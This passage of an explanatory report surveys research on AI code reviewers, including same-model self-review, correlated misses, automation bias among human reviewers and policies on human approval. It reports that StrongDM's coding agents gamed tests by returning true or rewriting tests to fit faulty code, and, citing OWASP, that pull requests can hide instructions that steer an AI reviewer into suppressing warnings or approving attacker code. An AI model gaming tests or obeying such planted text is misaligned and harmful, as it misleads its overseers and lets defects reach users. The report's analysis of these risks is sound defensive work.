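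A team that adds such rules must also decide which to keep, and the number of comments that mention a rule is a poor guide. Of 464 rules that had a chance to apply at GA technologies, 259 appeared in at least one comment that Kleene drafted, but only 94 led to a recorded code change. When Asada and colleagues read 79 further comments that named a rule, 45 contained no request for a change, often because the author had already dealt with the matter or could reasonably leave it for later. One rule appeared in 47 comments, seven of which led to a change.

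## AI reviewing code that AI wrote

Coding agents now write many of the pull requests that AI reviewers read, and often the same model does both jobs. In LeadDev's 2026 survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote (Kerner 2026, VentureBeat). The survey covered 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, of whom 325 finished it. Its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells code review and so has an interest in making self-review look widespread and worrying.

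In the same survey as the 47% figure, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before it is merged, although 58% said they understand the intent of such code but not every detail. Only 22% said their organisations track escaped defects, so most would have no figures on whether self-review lets more bugs through.

### Shared misses

An author and a reviewer are independent to the degree that their mistakes don't coincide, where the author's mistake is leaving a defect in the code and the reviewer's is missing it. Models from rival companies are not independent in this sense if they overlook the same bugs.

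Take two checkers that each miss 40% of defects. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If their misses are identical, both miss the same 40%, and the second checker adds nothing. For cases in between, with m for the miss rate of each checker and r for the correlation between their misses (0 if independent, 1 if identical):

share missed by both = m² + r × m(1 − m) = 0.16 + 0.24r

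A correlation of 0.5 gives 28%, so half of the benefit of independence is gone.

Two checkers with nothing in common can still miss the same defects, because some defects are harder to find than others. Suppose there are equal numbers of easy and hard defects, and each checker misses 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones, or 40% overall. If their misses are independent within each group, both will miss, on average, 1% of the easy defects and 49% of the hard ones, or 25% overall. That is more than the 16% expected if every defect were equally hard to find. A high rate of shared misses therefore doesn't prove that two models share a blind spot that other checkers lack.

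A coding agent usually tests and corrects its work before it opens a pull request, so the reviewer receives only the defects that the agent missed. A reviewer running the same model might miss them too. For example, if a shop's policy says "returns within 30 days" and the agent takes this to exclude day 30, the reviewer might read the policy the same way and accept the code. Even *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents can replace human reviewers, concedes that a model family may overlook the kinds of vulnerability it tends to write.

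### Codex reviewing Codex

OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code in Codex and to review it. Trębacz and colleagues argue that this can work because checking is often easier than writing. A reviewer needs only one good counterexample to show that a change is wrong, without the long search that writing a correct change may require.

The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Authors change the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests. The reviewer therefore finds things worth fixing in its own model's code. But OpenAI does not say how many human-written pull requests receive comments, so it is unclear whether 36% is high or low. The lower rate of changes could mean that the reviewer raises more false alarms on Codex's code, or that people are more willing to abandon a pull request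 they didn't write.

OpenAI also measured recall on known problems from its own code base while varying how much compute the reviewer could use. At every compute level, GPT-5.1-Codex found a larger share of the problems in human-written code than in Codex-written code, and its recall on Codex-written code fell faster as compute decreased. The reviewer may miss the same problems that Codex missed when writing the code. Alternatively, the bugs left in Codex's code may be subtler because Codex had already removed the obvious ones.

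This test can't measure shared misses well, because its known problems came from an earlier OpenAI reviewer's comments, which people had confirmed. A bug that both generations of the reviewer overlook would not be in the test.

Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer "remains similarly effective" on Codex's code. They acknowledge having no clean, direct measurement of this and rely mainly on how often the reviewer raises problems that code authors act on. Like an acceptance rate, this measure leaves out defects that nobody reported. If Codex's code contained more defects than human-written code, the reviewer could make as many useful comments on each and still miss more defects in Codex's.

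The same proxy would be hard to interpret if the model learned to write code that its own reviewer doesn't flag, a risk Trębacz raised in her talk. Useful comments on Codex's code would become rarer, but that would also happen if the code improved. OpenAI's figures support using Codex to review Codex, but they don't establish that it reviews Codex's code as well as it reviews human code. A direct test would need Codex-written code with known defects, which is one reason to test the reviewer separately on AI-written code before release.

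### Judging a patch in the same conversation

A model may rate its own code too highly for reasons other than gaps in its knowledge. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Attribution Bias* by changing only where the code appeared. Models wrote patches for SWE-bench tasks and rated how likely the patches were to be correct. They gave the rating in a new conversation, in answer to a follow-up question, or in the same reply as the patch.

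When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, its AUC was 0.99, so it almost always scored a working patch above a faulty one. The AUC fell to 0.92 when a follow-up question asked for the rating and to 0.89 when GPT-5 gave the rating in the same reply as the patch, mainly because it rated faulty patches higher than it did in a new conversation. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the AUC stayed at 0.99, even in the formats that made the patches look like Claude's own earlier work.

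The 0.99 is probably too high, since models may have seen SWE-bench tasks in training, but the drop is still informative because the task was the same. In another test, on insecure patches, telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference. The bias seems to come from continuing the conversation in which the model did the work. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 a larger reasoning budget didn't reliably remove the bias.

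A team can easily avoid most of this bias by starting the review in a new session. A model judges its own code less well when asked "is this correct?" right after finishing the task than when it opens the pull request in a new session. But a new session doesn't give the model any knowledge it lacked while writing the code, so it can still miss the same errors.

### A reviewer from another company

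The Rubber Duck feature in GitHub's command-line tool uses a model from another family to criticise the coding agent's plans and work. GitHub says that Claude Sonnet with Rubber Duck closed 74.7% of the performance gap between Sonnet and the stronger Claude Opus. That figure compares Sonnet plus the reviewer with each Claude model working alone, so it doesn't show how much of the gain using a second Sonnet as the reviewer would have produced. In May 2026, GitHub extended the feature so that Claude could also review work by GPT models (GitHub, 2026).

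Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, ran the missing comparison on 116 programming-contest problems. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions, and each then reviewed both sets without running the code. The reviewer had to return a complete program, either the original or a corrected version, which hidden tests then checked:

| Author | Reviewer | Faulty drafts repaired | Working drafts broken | Pass rate before and after |
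|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6% → 84.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6% → 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% → 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4% → 82.8% |

Claude repaired five more of GPT-5.5's faulty drafts than GPT-5.5 did, but GPT-5.5 repaired no more of Claude's than Claude did. If having a reviewer from a different vendor mattered most, the mixed pairs should have repaired more drafts in both directions. Claude was the better programmer on these problems, which could explain its success as a reviewer. Ten faulty drafts are also too few to reveal a modest difference. In one repair, Claude didn't find a bug and only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test program from reading the solution.

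Xiang and colleagues recommend submitting Claude's drafts without a review, which makes sense in their set-up because the reviewer's version replaces the author's. In one case, the reviewer, GPT-5.5, replaced a working method for computing medians with one that failed. A reviewer that could only comment would have raised a false alarm, which the author could have ignored.

The evidence for using a reviewer from a different model family is stronger outside programming. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models check answers to problems in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. Checking helped most when the answer came from a different family than the checker. Models were more likely to accept wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. Strong reasoning models gained little from checking their own answers, perhaps because they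 already do so while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers. This could also explain why Claude failed to improve its own drafts.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured more directly how often two models miss the same errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, then planted 150 errors in them. One review by Claude in a new session found 56. A second Claude review raised the total to 64, while a review by GPT-5.4 instead raised it to 85. Both models missed the other 65, or 43%. If each model had the same detection rate but their misses were independent, both would have missed about 36%.

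The extra 21 errors may partly reflect GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer in those runs, where it found 64 errors by itself, rather than the benefit of a second vendor. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors, against 82 for the mixed pair on the same material, a difference that could be due to chance. The marking partly relied on matching Korean keywords, which may also have favoured GPT-5.4 because 20 of the 30 Claude reviews were in English. On the code alone, Claude had the higher F1, at 41% against 30% for GPT-5.4 with the same instructions. A second vendor probably helps somewhat, but these results don't justify choosing a weaker reviewer just because another company made it.

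### More passes and more vendors

Running several reviews and combining their findings usually raises recall, whether the reviews come from one model or several, as *SWR-Bench* (2025) found on real pull requests. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, shows how quickly the benefit shrinks and what it costs. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short Python functions, and Dong selected 110 that passed the tests the model could see but failed hidden ones. Reviewers then had to decide whether to block each function:

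| Reviews | Faulty functions blocked | Correct functions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Eight by GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Twenty, from three models | 48.2% | 36.0% |

A single review by GPT-5.6 Terra blocked 10.7% of the faulty functions. Eight reviews together blocked about 30%, half of what they would have blocked if each had an independent 10.7% chance of catching any given faulty function. The later reviews mostly missed the same functions as the earlier ones. Adding other models increased the share of faulty functions blocked, but by then the reviewers were also blocking more than a third of the correct functions.

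Dong's comparison of vendors shows how easily a different threshold for blocking code can be mistaken for an inability to spot faults. Over eight reviews, Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same company as the model that wrote the code, blocked 26 percentage points fewer of the faulty functions than GPT-5.6 Terra. But Sonnet often raised objections without blocking the code. When Dong counted every finding, including those the reviewing model didn't consider serious enough to block the code, Sonnet flagged 59% of the faulty functions and GPT-5.6 Terra 35%. Sonnet also flagged more correct functions by that measure, 34% against 19%.

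Different models also tend to write the same bugs. Engineers have long tried to make software more reliable through N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a vote among the programs' outputs decides the result. This works best if the teams' mistakes don't coincide, but Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that they often do, partly because people read an ambiguous specification in the same way. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the idea with twelve models and 224 problems.

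They compared the number of tests that two programs both failed with the number expected by chance:

expected shared failures = (failures of A × failures of B) / number of tests

In an experiment on AI-written programs, about 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance on ordinary inputs, and about 72% did on edge cases. If one program fails six of 30 tests and another fails five, for example, they would share one failure by chance, on average. A majority vote among five programs from a mix of models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% when one model wrote all five. These figures are only indirect evidence about review, because the experiment tested models as authors and a reviewer might recognise a bug that it would have written itself.

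Several models can miss the same fault mainly because the code's written description is unclear. In Dong's study, the first three models never blocked 57 of the faulty functions. Two models later examined these cases and agreed that in 44 of them, the description didn't make clear what the hidden tests required. Adding a model from a fourth vendor won't reliably catch faults that violate unstated requirements.

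Adding a different kind of check may help more than adding another model. Dong also planted faults in 140 scientific data tables and checked them with GPT-5.6 Terra and with a program that applied fixed rules taken from the documentation. The program caught 92, the model caught 65, and together they caught 112. If their misses had been independent, they would have caught about 114 together. The program found duplicated rows, which the model never caught, while the model could identify a value that was physically impossible given the others in its row. The test used data tables rather than pull requests, but a linter or a test suite has the same advantage of working differently from a language model.

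Tests lose some of this advantage if the model that wrote the code also writes them. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes research in which model-written test suites reproduced the models' own error patterns. An agent that wrongly treats day 29 as the last day for refunds may write a test that expects no refund on day 30, and its faulty code will pass. Somebody who knows the refund policy should therefore supply the expected result for day 30 before the agent writes the code or the test.

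## How human reviewers perform with an AI reviewer beside them

Most teams that use an AI reviewer also have a person read the change, so what matters to them is how many defects the two find together. Even if the AI reviewer finds defects, a person using it may not find more than they would alone, because people may read less carefully once a tool has checked the code.

Let r be the share of defects that the tool finds, k the share of its correct findings that the person keeps, and a the share of the tool's missed defects that the person finds anyway:

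share found together = r × k + (1 − r) × a

Suppose a tool finds 40% of the defects in some code, and a reviewer working alone would find 50%. If she keeps every correct finding and still finds half of what the tool missed, together they find 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%. If she finds only a sixth of what the tool missed, they find 50%, no more than she would find alone. OpenAI's CriticGPT experiment is weak evidence of such a drop in what reviewers find themselves, since people working with the model wrote critiques no more comprehensive than the model's own.

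### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, traces the idea to aviation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result from it. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when the AI reviewer warns that `order` could be empty in the refund function and the human reviewer makes the author add a needless check. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the tool did not report, as when the AI reviewer finds nothing and the human reviewer approves the test for "less than 30", which she would normally have questioned.

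Anchoring, in code review, means looking mainly at the code the tool commented on. Suppose a pull request changes both the refund function and a function that emails receipts. The AI reviewer comments on the unused variable `window` in the refund function. The human reviewer goes to that line, reads the whole refund function and finds the day-30 bug, but skims the email function, which sends receipts to the wrong customer. She may not trust the tool at all, and may have read the refund function so closely because she doubted the comment. A warning that the tool makes mistakes could therefore reduce automation bias without reducing anchoring.

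The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment outside code review in which 2,784 people annotated material with AI help. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. In code review, disputing a comment usually takes more effort than accepting it, especially when the tool has attached a fix.

Warnings may not help much with wrong advice either. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Serafini and colleagues, who gave 76 people a version of ChatGPT rigged to recommend MD5, an insecure hash function. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompts overcame the participants' over-reliance. The participants were writing code rather than reviewing it, but reviewers face a similar decision about whether to accept a plausible suggestion.

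### ChatGPT's reviews and 29 developers

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues tested how human reviewers perform with an AI review. They planted 48 problems, ranging from duplicated code to logic errors, in small Java and Python programs. One function, for example, converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16. Twenty-nine developers, with an average of 11 years' programming experience, reviewed the programs under three conditions, with 24 reviews in each. In the first, developers had no AI review. In the second, they started from a review by ChatGPT, then running GPT-4. In the third, they started from a review that the researchers had written to cover every planted problem and presented as automatic.

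| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | Usually all |
| Problems reported per review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviewers together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time per review (median) | 37 min | 42 min | 50 min |
| Confidence out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

The differences in time and confidence could easily be due to chance. The extra problems that developers reported with ChatGPT's help were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and the planted problems averaged 2.2, compared with 1.6 for the other problems ChatGPT raised.

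ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average, and the developers kept 89% of what ChatGPT reported. By the formula above, the developers found only about 14% of the planted problems that ChatGPT had missed if they kept all of its correct findings, or about 22% if they kept 89% of them. This estimate is rough because it mixes an average with a median. It also isn't directly comparable to the 50% that developers found alone, since the problems ChatGPT missed may have been harder than the rest.

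The line counts are better evidence of anchoring. Each reviewer commented on about as many lines in every condition, but those who started from ChatGPT's review tended to choose the same lines as one another, so their comments were less widely spread than those of reviewers without it.

The experiment was too small to show that an AI review doesn't help. In Tufano and colleagues' statistical model, the estimated effect of ChatGPT's review on finding a planted problem was almost exactly zero, but the 95% interval implied by its standard error runs from halving the odds to doubling them. The complete review helped a great deal, but every comment in it was right, so that condition can't show whether developers would have rejected a wrong one.

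Pointing reviewers to a problem can also broaden what they look for. Tufano and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which 85 people reviewed code with or without existing comments. The comments helped them find certain kinds of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked.

GPT-4 is also far behind current AI reviewers, and a stronger tool changes how much people gain or lose by relying on it. Yang and colleagues estimate that people and Claude Opus 5 would together find 82.1% of the bugs in CRBugBench, but this assumes that the people would still catch everything they had caught without the tool. If they stopped searching and only passed on the tool's correct findings, the total would fall to the tool's own 71.9%, still well above the 50% that people had caught by themselves. But they would have to recognise the correct findings among the false alarms, and if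 they dismissed about 30% of the correct ones, the whole gain would disappear.

Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers inspect the code themselves before they see the AI review. *Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide first has reduced over-reliance in other AI-assisted decisions. Developers may not want to work that way. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar in which developers generally preferred an AI review at the start to an assistant they could question when they wished, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The experiment did not offer an AI review that appeared after the developers' own.

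### Defects that pass the checks

A newer experiment measured how well people catch mistakes when nothing signals a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, its code failed automatic checks, and a comment explained the fault. In the last two, its code passed the checks but broke a requirement or failed on an unusual input. The instructions said the checks covered only basic functionality and didn't guarantee correct code.

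Participants resolved 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect.

Passing checks resemble a clean AI review because in both cases the developer sees that a tool found no problems. But Dissanayake and colleagues had no comparison group that saw the same code without checks, so they can't show how many defects people missed because the checks passed and how many they would have missed anyway. The defects also differed greatly in difficulty: participants resolved 75% in one task and 8% in another.

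Skill in Python mattered more than familiarity with coding agents. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than those who rarely did.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better indication of whether they had resolved a defect than their confidence was. These ratings averaged 4.1 out of 5 for defects they resolved and 3.5 for those they missed. Participants also spent almost twice as long on tasks where they resolved the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8), though some of that time must have gone into repairing it. Developers may therefore get a better warning of missed defects by asking themselves what they checked than by asking how sure they feel.

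After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants their results. The share of silent defects resolved rose from 28% to 51% in the second half, while confidence hardly changed. Everyone received the feedback, so practice could explain the improvement just as well.

Alertness after a visible failure may also fade quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failed checks, and 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and participants did no better overall after a visible failure than before one. If the pattern is real, a run of good AI reviews could make people less likely to notice the next bad one. One regular AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues in an earlier interview that he stopped examining a system's work once he knew it was doing a good job.

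### Eye movements over code labelled as AI-written

Developers' accounts of how carefully they review can also differ from what eye tracking shows. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) reports an eye-tracking study of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but some passages were labelled as the work of an invented tool, CodeForgeAI, and shown with the prompt that had supposedly produced them. The same passage was labelled for some participants and not for others, so differences in the code couldn't explain differences in how people read it.

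Participants' eyes rested longer on labelled code. The label added about 15 seconds (60%) for one 25-line passage and about five seconds (33%) for a six-line passage, but made no meaningful difference for very short ones. The distance their eyes jumped between resting points stayed the same. Khojah and colleagues treat short jumps as a sign of detailed, line-by-line reading, and conclude that participants spent more time on labelled code without reading it more thoroughly. Many participants said they were more thorough with labelled code, while 20 of the 32 said they treated all the code alike.

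The conclusion about thoroughness goes further than the measurements allow. The length of eye jumps is only indirect evidence of care. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs, but some of the extra time in this experiment probably went into comparing the code with the prompt, which 14 participants said they had used. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not assess whether participants found them. The experiment therefore shows that a label changes how long people look at code, but not whether they find more faults.

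It was also about who had supposedly written the code, whereas an AI reviewer's comments show people where to look. A label seems to make people spend longer on the passage it marks. If a comment does the same, they may spend less time on the rest of the change.

### What developers at Microsoft report

Newman and colleagues ran the largest study of how reviewers see AI help. Three of the four authors work at Microsoft and studied their own company. The team interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, and then surveyed developers who had recently commented on code. They invited 28,130 people in July and August 2026 and used 2,590 responses, a response rate of 9%. Only 1% of respondents had no experience of AI review.

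| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| AI had improved the quality of their reviews | 78% (4% said it was worse) |
| AI had made their reviews faster | 68% (11% said slower) |
| AI comments left out important issues at least half the time | 54% |
| After relying on AI, they worried at least half the time that they had not looked closely enough | 46% |
| They reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted at least half the time | 35% |

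These answers are compatible, because a reviewer can get useful findings from the tool and still do less of her own checking. Judging by the 46%, many developers seem to suspect this of themselves. Also, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. The shift makes sense if the AI reviewer catches the low-level bugs. But if it misses important ones as often as respondents say, some will reach a human reviewer who has deliberately stopped looking for them.

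Developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests than those who didn't. Newman and colleagues suspect that heavy workloads lead people to adopt the tools. That would fit the interviews, but a survey taken at a single time can't establish whether workload is the cause. It also can't show how the same developers would have coped without AI. Their reviews may be faster, while the number of pull requests waiting for them grows just as quickly.

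For strategies that involve AI review, respondents chose up to two that had helped most among those they had used or seen. Newman and colleagues then estimated the probability that each would rank first:

| Strategy | Had used or seen it | Probability of ranking first |
|---|---|---|
| Authors run an AI review before asking for a human one | 69% | 29% |
| Several AI passes, or several agents, on one pull request | 55% | 20% |
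| Reusable instructions with the team's own expectations | 55% | 11% |
| Access to more of the relevant code and documents | 46% | 11% |

Newman and colleagues separately asked developers about changes to the wider review process. The most popular was expecting authors to check their own work before submitting it, which 27% placed among the two most helpful. More information about the author's intent (26%) and better documentation of the team's unwritten knowledge (19%) came next. The researchers acknowledge that developers' ratings don't show that any of these strategies work.

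The developers offered no strategy that would help prevent overreliance. The popular strategies improve the pull request or the AI review, and a better AI review could encourage people to rely on it more. The survey may have missed some remedies, because its options came from the interviews. One interviewee said he goes to the line an AI comment refers to and judges the code himself. That should protect him from wrong comments, but it leads him only to lines the tool has commented on.

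### Reported quality and measured defects

The 78% is good evidence that developers value the tool's help. It only weakly supports the claim that they catch more defects before the merge, because they can't tell which bugs they would have found without the tool.

Measured performance has sometimes contradicted people's impressions. *Helpful or Harmful?* cites an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which 47 people wrote code with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code on four of five tasks but rated their solutions as more secure. The paper also cites an experiment with 58 people and a single task that found only marginal differences in security, so the effect probably depends on the task. Tufano and colleagues found that an AI review did not significantly increase reviewers' confidence, so reviewers may be less prone to false confidence than people who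 write code with AI.

The survey has one advantage over the experiments because its respondents used 2026 tools on their own teams' code, while Tufano's developers used GPT-4 on small programs they had never seen. On balance, current AI reviewers probably raise the number of defects that a person reports, mainly because the tools now find so many themselves. The evidence that people search less well on their own is consistent with this but more limited. No experiment has measured both effects with a current reviewer on code that the participants maintain.

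Records from code-hosting sites are unlikely to fill the gap. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) compared how much independent review AI-written and human-written pull requests get. Which kind got more depended on whether they counted the developer who had started the coding agent as an independent reviewer or as the author, and either choice was defensible.

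### A decisive trial

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) still lists controlled and field studies of automation bias, fatigue and calibration among reviewers as future work. Large randomised trials in working teams are feasible, however. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes one at Meta in which some reviewers saw AI-written fixes for the problems they had raised. Their reviews took 5.5% longer, apparently because they felt responsible for checking the fixes too. The delay disappeared when Meta showed the fixes to code authors but collapsed them for reviewers. These trials measured time, though, and the extra checking could have been worthwhile if it prevented bad fixes.

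A trial of defect detection would need pull requests with known defects, which a team can take from its own history. Reviewers who know the code base would review them among ordinary changes, at their normal workload. The workload matters because 41% of the Microsoft respondents felt pressure to review faster at least half the time, and *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that studies disagree about whether time pressure worsens automation bias.

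The trial would randomly assign each review to one of three arrangements: no AI review, an AI review from the start, or an AI review that appears only after the person has submitted her own comments. It would also vary what the AI review contained:

| AI review | What the trial would measure |
|---|---|
| Reports the known defect | How often the reviewer keeps a correct finding |
| Makes a plausible but false claim | How often she acts on it |
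| Reports nothing, although a defect exists | How many more defects she misses than with no AI review |
| Comments correctly on different code | The same, when the tool has drawn her attention elsewhere |

Comparing the last two rows would help separate automation bias from anchoring. If reviewers missed more defects only when the tool had commented elsewhere, the comments probably drew their attention away. If they also missed more when the tool made no comments, they would be treating a clean review as evidence that the code was sound. In the refund example, the trial would compare how often people noticed the day-30 bug after a clean review, after a comment about the email function, and without any AI review.

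Most of the AI reviews in the trial should be unaltered. If half of them were wrong, participants would soon stop trusting the tool, and researchers would learn little about how people behave with a reviewer that is usually right. The trial should also run for weeks so that participants have time to get used to the tool.

The main result would be the share of known defects in the person's final review, together with the number of false claims she passed on and the time she took. Suppose people find 50% of the defects alone and the researchers want to detect a rise to 60%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, each condition needs about this many defects:

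n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 384

Tufano and colleagues had about a quarter as many in each condition. The true requirement is higher because reviews by the same person are not independent, and higher still if the researchers want a separate answer for silent or mistaken reviews. Any pull request with a known defect would also need to be blocked from merging, whether or not the reviewer notices the bug.

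## Whether a human must approve each change

Research on how people work with an AI reviewer usually assumes that a person looks at each change before it is merged. Some companies merge a growing share of changes without anyone looking at them first. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on what the AI reviewer has the power to do.

An AI reviewer can be given the power to comment, block or approve. A comment only reports a problem. A block also holds up the merge until somebody fixes the problem or overrules the reviewer. An approval can give the consent a change needs before it is merged into the main code. GitHub gives human reviewers the same three options when they submit a review.

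Missed defects do more harm when an AI reviewer can approve changes, as false alarms do when it can block them. Suppose the reviewer overlooks the day-30 bug in the refund function. If it can only comment or block, a colleague still has to approve the change and may notice the bug. If the AI's approval is enough, the bug goes straight into the main code. A reviewer that finds half of all serious bugs and rarely raises a false alarm would therefore be useful for blocking changes but would make a poor sole approver.

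Letting an AI reviewer approve changes also gives attackers more to gain. A pull request's title, description and code can all contain hidden instructions for the reviewer, according to the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. If these instructions work on a reviewer that can only comment, they suppress a warning, but on one that can approve changes, they get the attacker's code merged. A change to a standing instruction file such as AGENTS.md could influence every later review, so OWASP says a person should approve any edit to these files.

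Anthropic's Code Review can only comment, though a team can use its output to build a merge gate. The gate must handle reviews that the service skips because the customer has reached its monthly spending cap. Copilot, Codex and CodeRabbit also post their findings as comments on pull requests. The clearest examples of AI approval come from companies' internal systems, such as Meta's RADAR, which approves and merges some changes without human review.

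### What OWASP and Debian ask for

Newman and colleagues place OWASP and the Debian project at one extreme of a dispute, requiring human review, and the software company StrongDM at the other, forbidding it. The three organisations' own texts are less sharply opposed.

OWASP's argument concerns changes written with AI:

1. Somebody must be responsible for the correctness, security and maintenance of every change.
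2. An AI tool can't take that responsibility, so it falls on the developer who accepts the code.
3. A developer can't properly take responsibility for code that she has not reviewed and understood.
4. A person must therefore review, understand and approve every AI-written change before the merge, and an AI review can't take the place of a human one.

The approver could be the developer who prompted the AI. But OWASP also says that AI-written code should not bypass the team's usual code review, and that sensitive files should have designated reviewers. It recommends recording who approved each change and which model helped write it.

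The argument assumes that reviewers understand the changes they approve, but OWASP itself describes how they may not. Coding agents often edit files unrelated to their task, such as tests or build settings, and reviewers who concentrate on the requested change overlook these edits. OWASP calls this the most common failure in reviewing agents' work, though it gives no data. It recommends that people read every file, which takes more of their time just as the amount of code is growing.

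Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, voted on AI use in August 2026. The nine options listed in the *vote 002 results* (2026) ranged from a ban to permission with conditions. "Responsible Use of Generative AI" won, according to Linuxiac's *Debian Says Yes to Generative AI, but Keeps Humans Accountable*. In a direct comparison of two losing options, 273 voters preferred conditional permission to a ban and 111 preferred the ban.

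The winning text in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) expects contributors to understand, review and test AI output before they submit it, and holds them accountable for the result. It does not require a second person to approve each change, and it does not discuss whether an AI reviewer may approve anything. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* points out that people who check others' contributions still have only the diff to judge, because contributors don't have to disclose that a model wrote the code.

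Other open-source projects have similar rules. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study by Hora and Robbes of the 1,000 most-starred repositories on GitHub. Of the 118 that had an AI policy, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement, which can mean much less than a second person's approval.

### StrongDM's case against human review

McCarthy (2026), StrongDM's co-founder and chief technology officer, sets out the company's position in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*. His rules include "Code must not be reviewed by humans". Newman and colleagues describe this rule as part of the company's instructions to its agents, but McCarthy presents it as a guideline for teams that want to work as StrongDM does.

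He leaves much of the reasoning implicit. It can be reconstructed like this:

1. Since late 2024, coding agents on long tasks have tended to build on correct work instead of accumulating errors.
2. What matters about a program is how it behaves, and a team can check that without reading the code.
3. If the coding agent can't tamper with those checks, they are better evidence than a person's reading.
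4. People should therefore decide what the software must do and leave both writing and reviewing to agents.

StrongDM's early agents cheated on narrow tests by writing code that simply returned `true`. They could also rewrite a test to match faulty code. The company therefore describes what users should be able to do in "scenarios", which it often stores outside the code base. Agents build the software, the company runs it through the scenarios, and a language model judges the results. McCarthy calls the resulting measure satisfaction:

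satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user / all runs observed

StrongDM built imitations of the outside services its software depends on, including Slack and Google Drive, so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour. It can use these imitations to test failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services.

For the refund function, a scenario could have a customer return a lamp on day 30 and expect her money back. This would expose the bug no matter how the agent had written the code. But a high average can hide a serious fault. If one run in 50 involves day 30 and only those runs fail, satisfaction is still 98%. An average is even less informative about security, because an attacker looks for the one path that fails. This matters for StrongDM's own products, since it builds security infrastructure.

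OWASP and StrongDM agree that passing tests prove little if the agent that wrote the code also controls the tests. OWASP wants a person to read the tests, while StrongDM keeps its scenarios where the agent is less able to change them. McCarthy's account includes no defect rates or comparison with reviewed code, so it shows that a company can work this way but not how safe the result is.

This way of working is also expensive. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day on AI. The company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, which did not limit its developers' AI budgets, spent $856 per developer on Claude Code in all of April 2026.

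### A company where human review declined

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* has the best data on what happens as a company moves towards automated review. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only to 1.5 times. AI reviewers took over much of the work:

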